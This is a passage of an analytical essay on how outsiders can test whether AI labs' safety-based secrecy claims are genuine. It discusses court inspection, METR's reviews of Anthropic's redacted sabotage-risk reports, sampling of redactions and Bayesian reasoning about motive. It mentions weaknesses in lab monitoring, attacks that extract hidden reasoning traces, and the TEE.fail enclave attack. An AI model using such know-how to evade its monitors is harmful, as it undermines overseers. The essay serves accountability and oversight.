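People know about the B-29 report and FST because somebody suspected a problem and spent years pursuing it. A secret that protects the public as promised usually stays secret. The National Archives' website adds slightly to this selection bias. According to its page *NARA and Declassification*, it posts the documents ISCAP releases, but only a notice when the panel upholds an agency's decision. Someone who judged classification by that collection would see none of the documents the panel decided to keep entirely secret.

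Looking only at disclosed cases can make unfounded secrecy claims seem much more common than they are. Suppose organisations make 1,000 secrecy claims, of which 100 are unfounded. Clues and complaints lead to disclosure in half of the unfounded cases but only 5% of the 900 sound ones. The public then learns about 50 unfounded claims and 45 sound ones, so more than half of the disclosed claims are unfounded, although the true share is 10%.

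The bias can also run the other way, because an organisation with something terrible to hide will fight harder to keep it secret, and may settle a lawsuit or destroy the evidence. Other secrecy claims go untested because judges trust them. Most courts did this with TrueAllele's code, and their refusals to order disclosure are not evidence either way about whether the code had faults like FST's.

Disclosures are more reliable evidence when they aren't prompted by suspicion. SFAS 131 applied to well-run and badly run companies alike, and the Census Bureau collected factory data regardless of what the owners were hiding. For AI labs, the closest equivalents would be a new disclosure law, or an auditor who picks redactions at random and reads the originals.

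### How far to trust a new claim

Past cases suggest starting from the assumption that a contested secrecy claim is fairly likely to cover too much. ISCAP released at least part of three quarters of the documents that agencies had withheld. In its dispute with Epic, Apple dropped about two fifths of the privilege claims that were questioned. Both figures cover only material that somebody had challenged, and ISCAP's includes secrets that had merely grown old. Even so, an outsider can reasonably start by assuming that a lab withholding a whole document could probably release some of it.

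A withheld document is less likely to need no protection at all. The panel released 32% of its documents in full, and the same biases make that figure too high for secrecy claims in general.

No comparable figure exists for how often secrecy claims were outright pretexts. ISCAP decides whether information still needs protection, not why an official classified it. The judges in the *Reynolds* litigation found no fraud, and Matthews and colleagues found no deliberate bias in FST. The segment studies find hidden motives but do not count the companies that had them. Anyone who needs a starting probability of pretext should therefore try several values and check whether the conclusion changes.

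Overclaiming is probably more common than pretext because it doesn't require dishonesty. An official may lose a job for releasing a dangerous page but is seldom criticized for withholding a harmless one, and a lab's staff face similar incentives. However, the evidence makes the difference look larger than it is, because overclaiming is easier to prove. A reader can spot an unnecessary redaction by looking at the original, but proving a pretext also requires evidence of what somebody was thinking.

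These rates apply best to material that a lab can release in part, such as test reports and descriptions of safeguards. They are a poor guide to model weights, because a lab cannot black out the dangerous part of a model as it can with a document. A lab's own record is more relevant where it has one. For example, OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, which suggests that the company had overestimated the danger.

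## Having a neutral party inspect the withheld material

Past cases give only a rough idea of how far to trust a new secrecy claim. A neutral person can check the claim itself by reading the withheld material, without making it public. Courts have used this method for decades, and some AI labs now let outside evaluators read text that they redact for everyone else.

### Inspection in court

In camera review means a judge reads the disputed documents in private. Congress gave judges this power over classified records in freedom of information cases in 1974, a year after the Supreme Court ruled in *EPA v. Mink* that they did not have it. The judge sees the whole document but usually publishes only a ruling and a general explanation. The person requesting the document cannot argue about text they have not read, so the judge hears a detailed explanation from only one side. A Vaughn index, an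 itemised list of what the agency is withholding, partly makes up for this.

If a case involves too many documents for a judge to read, the court can appoint a special master, often a lawyer or retired judge, to read them and report back. In the 1980s *The Washington Post* sought Pentagon records about the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. The records ran to about 2,000 documents, so the trial judge appointed an outside lawyer to draw a sample and summarise each side's arguments. The D.C. Circuit let the appointment stand in *In re Department of Defense* (1988).

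Courts can also use the two methods together. In *Epic v. Apple*, a magistrate judge privately read some of the documents Apple had called privileged, and special masters later ruled on the claims still in dispute.

Source-code inspection lets the opposing side's experts read the secret code under a protective order that limits what they may do with it. The model order for patent cases in San Francisco's federal court puts the code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection. The experts can take notes and request printouts of short passages, but cannot copy the code. The owner learns the experts' names in advance and can object to one who works for a competitor. The experts report to the lawyers and the court, so the public may learn nothing. In the FST case, for example, the judge barred the defence team from discussing the DNA software it had examined.

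AI labs have already undergone such inspections. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers and experts for a group of authors examine its training data on an isolated computer at its San Francisco office. Inspectors who use a lab's equipment rely on the lab to be careful as well as honest. In a separate case, experts for *The New York Times* searched training data on machines that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI's engineers erased some of their work, apparently by accident.

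### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Outside court, the most detailed inspections of a lab's redactions come from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, and let it interview key employees (METR, 2025).

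Anthropic blacked out five passages in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, examined them by four criteria:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
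- whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security, meaning the protection of Anthropic's own systems. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

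This is good evidence that Anthropic was not using safety as a cover for these redactions, since it gave a commercial reason for most of them. But METR assessed only the text that Anthropic had visibly blacked out, not whether Anthropic should have published the facts it supplied in private messages. One of those facts was that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had checked those tasks by hand, which reassured METR. The risk report had no black bar to show readers that this detail was missing.

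METR was more critical of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), METR's October review recommended publishing four of the redacted items. The private version described past cases of worrying behaviour by models and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading it, METR thought two possible routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It still agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough.

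A reader of both versions can also notice when a lab sounds more certain in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

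### The evidence Anthropic refused to show Parliament

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them.

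Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated reason, which was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

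Anthropic's reason could be commercial or a matter of safety. A faster rival might take its customers, but Anthropic also argues that the whole industry is moving dangerously fast. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White explicitly gave a commercial reason, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive", and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

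Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in private.

Byrne's request tests whether Anthropic's reason for withholding the material applies to Members of Parliament. They do not build AI models, so the material could help a rival only if it leaked from the committee. That is a real risk, and Anthropic can bind METR's staff by contract but may not be able to do the same with politicians. If Anthropic refuses again, it should say whether it fears a leak and whether it would let a few members read the report in a supervised room. Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason for refusing, so the refusal is not a safety pretext.

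### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it would show this information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

The team has six members. According to 春夏冬, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the architecture of its models. It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would be risky, and the architecture is seldom relevant to a risk assessment. When it is relevant, staff can share it with special approval.

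Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories defined beforehand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it does not reveal the hidden text, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

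These terms are a clear improvement. In March, Anthropic could still veto METR's whole review, though it did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with several companies in which any participant could withdraw without the public learning of it, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The November study of Anthropic's research is not a fair test of the new terms, because METR began it in August and Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

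OpenAI announced its own agreements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares both arrangements with a judge's private reading.

| | In camera review | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole disputed document | Most internal tools and systems, with the exclusions above | What each agreed scope covers |
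| Publication rights | The judge publishes a ruling, but not the secret | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Payment | Public funds | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others |
| Who chooses the inspector | The court system | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each assessor's agreement |
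| May the inspector judge the reason for secrecy? | Yes, this is the judge's main task | Yes, for redactions to METR's reports | Unclear |

A delay in publication can be harmless if it gives a lab time to fix a flaw the assessor found, but it does more damage if it lasts until the lab has released the model. An assessor can deal with this by publishing the date it finished the work and the date the lab allowed publication.

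### Whether the inspectors are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

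Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism, and METR's reviews have not been especially gentle. The rest still applies, because Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. Anthropic compares the arrangement to having resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it free access and tokens to use their models. Free access still matters to an organisation whose work depends on it. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, because the pooled or government fund it would prefer does not exist. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December.

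A lab that chooses its own inspector can also avoid others. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government testing institute. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a court would not have let one party choose the inspector alone.

### Testing a model without seeing it

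A lab may not want to give an evaluator its model's weights, and the evaluator may not want to give the lab its test questions, because the lab could train the model to answer them. Several technical methods let them run the test without sharing either.

One method uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts data while working on it, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The lab loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and only the scores come out. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped the test for another program. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute in 2024. The trial used GPT-2 and a public dataset in place of real secrets.

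The protection is weaker against someone who can physically reach the machine. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from enclaves on recent servers. An attacker with such keys can forge the chip's signature. A lab that runs the test in its own data centre has physical access to the machine, but moving the test elsewhere puts the weights at risk.

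Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. A lab could use one to prove that a score came from a particular model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. Leading models are much larger, and a serious test needs thousands of runs. Calculating directly on encrypted data is also possible but still far too slow for models of this size.

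A simpler tool is already practical for documents. When a lab publishes a redacted report, it can also publish a cryptographic hash of the original, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. An inspector who reads the original a year later can recalculate the code and confirm that the lab has not rewritten it. The lab should add random characters to the original before computing the hash, or someone could guess a short redacted passage and test the guess against the code.

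These methods help establish what a model can do or whether a document is authentic, but they cannot show why a lab kept something secret.

### Sampling redactions

A lab may make hundreds of redactions in a year, more than an inspector can study carefully. A random sample gives a fair estimate for the whole set and is much harder to manipulate than examples that the lab or its critics choose.

1. The lab numbers every redaction it made in a given period, records its reason for each, and publishes hashes of the originals.
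2. Someone outside the lab draws the sample, using public random numbers generated after the list is final.
3. The inspector reads each original. A redaction is justified if disclosing the text would cause the harm the lab named, too broad if only part of the text would, and unjustified if none of it would.
4. A second inspector classifies the same redactions without seeing the first one's answers, and they publish how often they agreed.
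5. The inspectors publish the counts, sorted by the lab's stated reason. The lab can reply but cannot change them.

Suppose the inspectors sample 40 of a lab's 400 redactions and find 24 justified, 10 too broad and 6 unjustified. The estimated share of unjustified redactions is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples than the textbook formula, gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 29%. The best estimate is that 60 of the 400 redactions were unjustified, but the number could plausibly be from 28 to 116.

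That range is wide enough to affect the verdict. In *Meeropol v. Meese* (1986), a freedom of information case, the D.C. Circuit called a 25% error rate in a sample unacceptably high, and the sample of 40 cannot rule out a rate that high. A sample of 160 redactions with the same 15% result would narrow the range to between 10% and 21%.

In its March review, METR found none of Anthropic's five redactions wholly unjustified. METR checked all five, so there is no sampling error for that report. But the review is weak evidence about Anthropic's redactions in general, because a lab whose redactions were unjustified 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of five in a row passing.

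Counting redactions also gives one hidden word the same weight as ten hidden pages. Inspectors should therefore record the length of each redaction and, as METR did, whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the risk.

To detect a pretext, it is most useful to know whether the lab gave the right reason for each redaction. Of the 6 unjustified redactions, 4 might be real trade secrets that the lab had labelled as dangers to the public, and the other 2 might be harmless. An outsider would have good reason to suspect a pretext if all the lab's mistakes made commercial secrets look like safety measures. Carelessness would be more likely if the lab had also labelled some dangerous passages as trade secrets.

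If sampled redactions turn out to be unjustified, the lab should recheck the ones nobody sampled, starting with those that carry the label it most often got wrong. In *Bonner v. Department of State* (1991), the D.C. Circuit similarly held that an agency cannot settle the matter simply by releasing the sampled documents it wrongly withheld, because the sample represents all the others.

### What an inspector can miss

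A lab can leave facts out of a document instead of redacting them. Inspectors can find these omissions only by comparing the published report with the internal documents its writers used, which requires wider access than reading the redacted passages. METR's team at Anthropic may have enough access to do this. An assessor with a narrow agreed scope may not, and should publish that scope so that readers do not take its silence on other matters as approval.

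An inspector's expertise is usually technical. A biologist can judge whether a redacted passage would help someone make a toxin, but not whether that was why an executive removed it. If a lab removes a passage to hide a poor test result and the passage also happens to be dangerous, the redaction can pass inspection even though the safety reason is a pretext.

To judge motive, the inspector needs a record of who requested each redaction, when they requested it, what reason they wrote down, and whether an earlier draft gave a different reason. Labs could easily keep such a log. If lawyers made the decisions, legal privilege might prevent the inspector from seeing the log, as Anthropic's exclusion for legal material suggests. The lab could avoid this by having its safety staff write down the reason for each safety redaction before the lawyers see the redaction.

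## Weighing the evidence and choosing what to do

An inspector may learn from a lab's redaction log that its lawyers requested half the redactions, a fact with many possible explanations. An outsider who has also compared the lab's decisions and tracked how its stated reasons changed will have a dozen facts like this, some pointing to safety as the motive and others to competition. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they use documents and interviews to explain a single event, such as a war or a tax reform.

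### Evidence a claim must survive and evidence that nearly proves it

Political scientists use process tracing for such cases. They work out what each explanation predicts about the steps that led to the event, then check whether those steps happened. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, Van Evera grades predictions by certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the explanation is very unlikely to be true without it, and unique if no other explanation makes it. The table applies Van Evera's four tests to a lab that says it hides reasoning traces to prevent misuse.

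| Test | Van Evera's example | Evidence about the lab | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop (certain, not unique) | The accused was in town on the day of the murder | Someone at the lab knew of the danger when it hid the traces | Passing proves little; failing nearly rules out the safety reason |
| Smoking gun (unique, not certain) | The suspect held a smoking gun moments after the shooting | The executive in charge wrote privately, before the decision, that misuse was the reason | Passing nearly proves the safety reason; failing hardly weakens it |
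| Doubly decisive (both) | A security camera filmed the bank robbers' faces | A full recording of the meeting where the executives decided | Nearly settles the matter either way |
| Straw in the wind (neither) | Hitler's order for the Holocaust probably left a written record | A safety researcher attended the meeting | Counts slightly either way |

Van Evera concedes that researchers mostly have to work with straws in the wind.

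The same fact can be a strong or weak test, depending on what else we believe. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* uses the example of a timid suspect in "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. The man's timidity clears him if timid men never commit savage murders, but counts only slightly in his favour if they occasionally do. Likewise, a missing risk assessment counts more against a lab whose own rules require one.

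Holmes clears the other suspects and concludes that the horse kicked the trainer. Inferring a lab's motive by elimination is riskier because there are more possible motives than Holmes had suspects.

Collier notes that several straws in the wind can together be important evidence. But the four tests provide no method for combining these clues, especially when they conflict.

### Bayes' rule

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories, because evidence differs in degree and not in type. They measure each piece by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule then gives its effect:

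odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) gives the example of a place where it snows on a quarter of New Year's Days, so the odds of snow are 1 to 3. A meteorologist studies the weather on 25 December and finds a pattern three times as common before a snowy New Year's Day as before a dry one. This triples the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

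Kaplow points out that improbable evidence can still be strong, because only the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations matters. Suppose an outsider looks for a message in which an executive asks the safety team to justify hiding traces from rivals. The chance of finding one might be 20% if competition was the real reason and 1% if safety was. Finding one would then multiply the odds of competition by 20, while finding none would multiply them by only 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.8, since such messages rarely come to light.

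A lab's public statement that it acted for safety is usually weak evidence because the lab would be very likely to make it whether safety was the real reason or a pretext. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a source made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely the source was to make it under each explanation. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) warns that extracted reasoning can "help others reproduce the model's capabilities". A company worried about rivals would be as likely to write that as one worried about criminals.

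Some actions that take substantial effort also fit either motive. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's test attacks for extracting hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI evidently cares about keeping traces secret, but it could have done this work for either reason.

The ratio also depends on which explanations an outsider compares. In Fairfield and Charman's example, police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. "Safety was not the reason" is too vague to compare with anything, so an outsider should name the alternatives. Some may concern the product rather than criminals or rivals. For example, in February 2025 OpenAI said that o3-mini's raw trace stayed hidden because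 "it's hard to understand", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*.

Motives can also coexist. Fairfield and Charman handle this with five separate explanations, which range from almost entirely one motive, through an even mixture, to almost entirely the other.

### A worked example with hidden traces

A hypothetical lab says it hides its model's traces so that criminals cannot copy the model's hacking skills. For simplicity, assume that an outsider has ruled out every reason except safety and competition and wants to know which weighed more. The outsider has no initial view, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses.

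| Finding | Probability if competition decided | Probability if safety decided | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab shows fuller summaries soon after a rival displays its traces | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It refuses, without explanation, to let vetted researchers read the traces | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| It loses sales by turning away customers it cannot identify, to keep criminals from using the model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

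The odds become 1 × 2.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of competition. This is a probability of about 71%, which is the odds divided by the odds plus one (2.5 ÷ 3.5).

This calculation assumes the findings are independent, but they may not be. Suppose the product team rushed out the summaries to match the rival, and turned the researchers away the same week because nobody had time to arrange their access. The refusal would then be equally likely whether the lab originally hid the traces for safety or for competition, so its ratio is 1. The odds fall to 2.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%.

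An outsider should ask how probable the second finding is under each explanation once the first is known. If the rush explains only part of the refusal, the ratio might be 1.4, and the probability of competition about 64%. In the extreme case, the second finding only repeats the first. Fairfield and Charman (2018) show in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* that a correct calculation gives the same result when the same fact is entered twice, so five news stories based on one interview are little better evidence than one.

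The starting odds matter too. Older secrecy disputes do not supply a rate of pretext, so the table tries several starting points.

| Starting probability of competition | After all three findings | If the first two share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 12% |
| 25% | 45% | 29% |
| 50% | 71% | 56% |
| 75% | 88% | 79% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

Someone who trusts the lab and someone who distrusts it would still disagree after seeing the same three findings, because the findings are weak. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, like sound, adding 10 for each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio. The three findings total about 4 decibels, slightly more than the smallest change in loudness that people notice, which is about 3. They suggest calling evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

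They acknowledge that no procedure turns an interview or a memo into an exact probability, so numbers can give a guess "false precision". Their analysis of one Chilean tax reform was longer than the original article, which covered three other cases as well. Other political scientists have questioned whether the method's benefits justify this much effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) defends it against them. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a colleague's argument that researchers have to make these judgments anyway, and that stating them as numbers makes them visible.

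That argument is most persuasive when two people disagree. A defender of the invented lab might say that a company hiding traces for safety would still respond to a popular rival 40% of the time, not 20%. Changing that number lowers the result from 71% to 56%. They can then check how safety-minded companies have responded to rivals, instead of arguing about whether the lab is honest.

### How sure an outsider needs to be

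Whether 71% is enough depends on what the outsider plans to do and how harmful a mistake would be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains a formula that the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed in 1968 for this kind of decision. Under this formula, a juror should convict only if the probability of guilt, multiplied by the harm of acquitting a guilty person, exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm of convicting an innocent one.

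For a secrecy claim, let W be the harm of wrongly rejecting a genuine safety reason and A the harm of wrongly accepting a pretext. If p is the probability of pretext, the outsider should act when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × W. Rearranged, the condition is:

p > W ÷ (W + A)

If wrongly rejecting a genuine reason is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting a pretext, the threshold for acting is a 90% probability (9 ÷ 10) that the reason is a pretext. That may be about right for a campaign to force the lab to publish its traces, because nobody can recall them if the danger proves real. The ratio is a value judgment. Someone who thought the first error only three times as bad would act above 75%, and someone who thought the two equally bad would act above 50%.

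Asking for a private inspection does much less harm if the lab's reason is genuine. It takes some staff time and creates a small risk of a leak. If missing a pretext would be nine times as bad as making a needless request, the threshold for asking is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Every result in the table of starting points is above that, so even someone who began by trusting the lab should ask. The results exceed the 90% threshold only for someone who started at 90%, and who was therefore already at that threshold before seeing any evidence.

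Kaplow adds that settling the matter may take only a few documents or a search of a huge organisation's files. An outsider should therefore begin by asking for information that is easy to provide, such as the dates of the risk assessment and the decision.

The amount of evidence critics require before alleging pretext also affects how labs behave. Kaplow points out that punishing people on weaker evidence deters more wrongdoing but also discourages more innocent conduct. If critics accused labs of pretext on thin evidence, some labs would invent fewer reasons, but honest labs might stop explaining themselves because critics could attack each explanation.

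### Five verdicts and their remedies

One objection to Kaplan's formula in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes is that a court often cannot choose a middle course, such as holding someone partly liable. Outsiders have more options, and the table lists a proportionate response for each verdict.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Disclosure would add real harm, and the lab's conduct fits its reason | Accept the secrecy and set a date to check again |
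| Unsupported | Nobody has shown that disclosure would add harm | Ask the lab for its evidence, or for a private inspection |
| Too broad | Only part of the item is dangerous, or only some audiences are | Ask for the safe part, or for access for safe audiences |
| Mixed | Safety was a real reason, but so was something the lab left out | Ask the lab to correct its statement and to reconsider anything it would not withhold for safety alone |
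| Contrived | Safety played little or no part in the decision | Ask for a public correction, report any breach of law, and have a neutral party decide what can be released |

The size of the danger and the lab's motive are separate questions, so a claim can get a verdict on each. In the worked example, 71% is the probability that competition weighed more than safety. The probability that the lab invented its safety reason must be lower, because the 71% includes cases where safety also mattered. The lost sales suggest that safety did matter, so "mixed" is a better verdict than "contrived". A probability of 71% is more than enough to justify asking the lab to mention competition, because that is a small request.

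O'Shei reports that small models OpenAI trained on coding and defensive security work did better with exact traces than with summaries. This gives some support to hiding the exact traces of OpenAI's strongest models. But the comparison doesn't show whether users could safely have something fuller than a summary, so the secrecy may be too broad. It is fair to call OpenAI's motives mixed, though OpenAI itself named competitive advantage as one of them in 2024. Outsiders could reasonably ask OpenAI to test rewritten traces in the same way, and to mention both safety and competitive advantage whenever it defends the policy.

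Showing that a lab's safety reason is a pretext does not by itself justify publishing what the lab withheld. Suppose an outsider is 98% sure that a lab withheld a biology test report because the results were embarrassing. The report also contains laboratory details, and publishing it in full would carry a 2% chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 billion of damage, an expected harm of $20 million. If full publication would bring the public $5 million in benefits, the full report should stay unpublished. The outsider's confidence about the motive doesn't change this calculation, because the details are equally dangerous whatever the executives were thinking. Similarly, Kaplow argues that a regulator may be right to refuse a nuclear power plant a licence even if the chance of disaster is small.

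The lab should still correct its statement, and a neutral reader should separate the embarrassing results from the laboratory details so that the lab can publish the results. The lab may keep the details secret if it gives a new, true reason, much as the Supreme Court left the Commerce Department free to try again to justify the census question.

### Writing a fair public finding

A public finding should state the lab's claim accurately, give the evidence on both sides, and use words no stronger than the evidence allows. For an unsupported claim, "the company has not shown that disclosure would cause harm" is fair, while "the company's safety claim is false" is not. "Pretext" and "contrived" should wait until the evidence passes the higher threshold. A newspaper could report on the invented lab like this:

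> The company says it hides its model's reasoning traces so that criminals cannot copy the model's hacking skills. Reporters found evidence that competition was also a reason, and probably the larger one. The company gave users fuller summaries eleven days after a rival displayed its traces. It also refused to let vetted researchers read its own traces and did not say why. But it loses sales by turning away customers it cannot identify, which suggests that its concern about criminals is real. Reporters have not seen the company's internal records and do not conclude that it invented the safety reason. They sent the company these findings on 9 March, and it replied on 16 March that [the company's answer, in its own words].

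The lab needs to see the specific findings and the proposed verdict before publication, with enough time to check its records, because a general request for comment gives it little to answer. The outsider should also say which records would change the verdict, and offer to have a neutral party read them if they are sensitive. If the lab does not reply, the outsider should report that without treating silence as an admission, since many companies decline all requests for comment.

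A well-documented reply from the lab can change the result. Suppose the lab explains that it turned the researchers away because someone in an earlier access programme had leaked a trace, and it produces an incident report written before the refusal. The refusal now has an explanation, so its ratio of 2 no longer applies and the probability that competition decided the matter falls to about 56%. The newspaper should then delete "and probably the larger one". If the lab first mentions the leak in its reply and has no earlier record of it, the newspaper should print the explanation but give it less weight.
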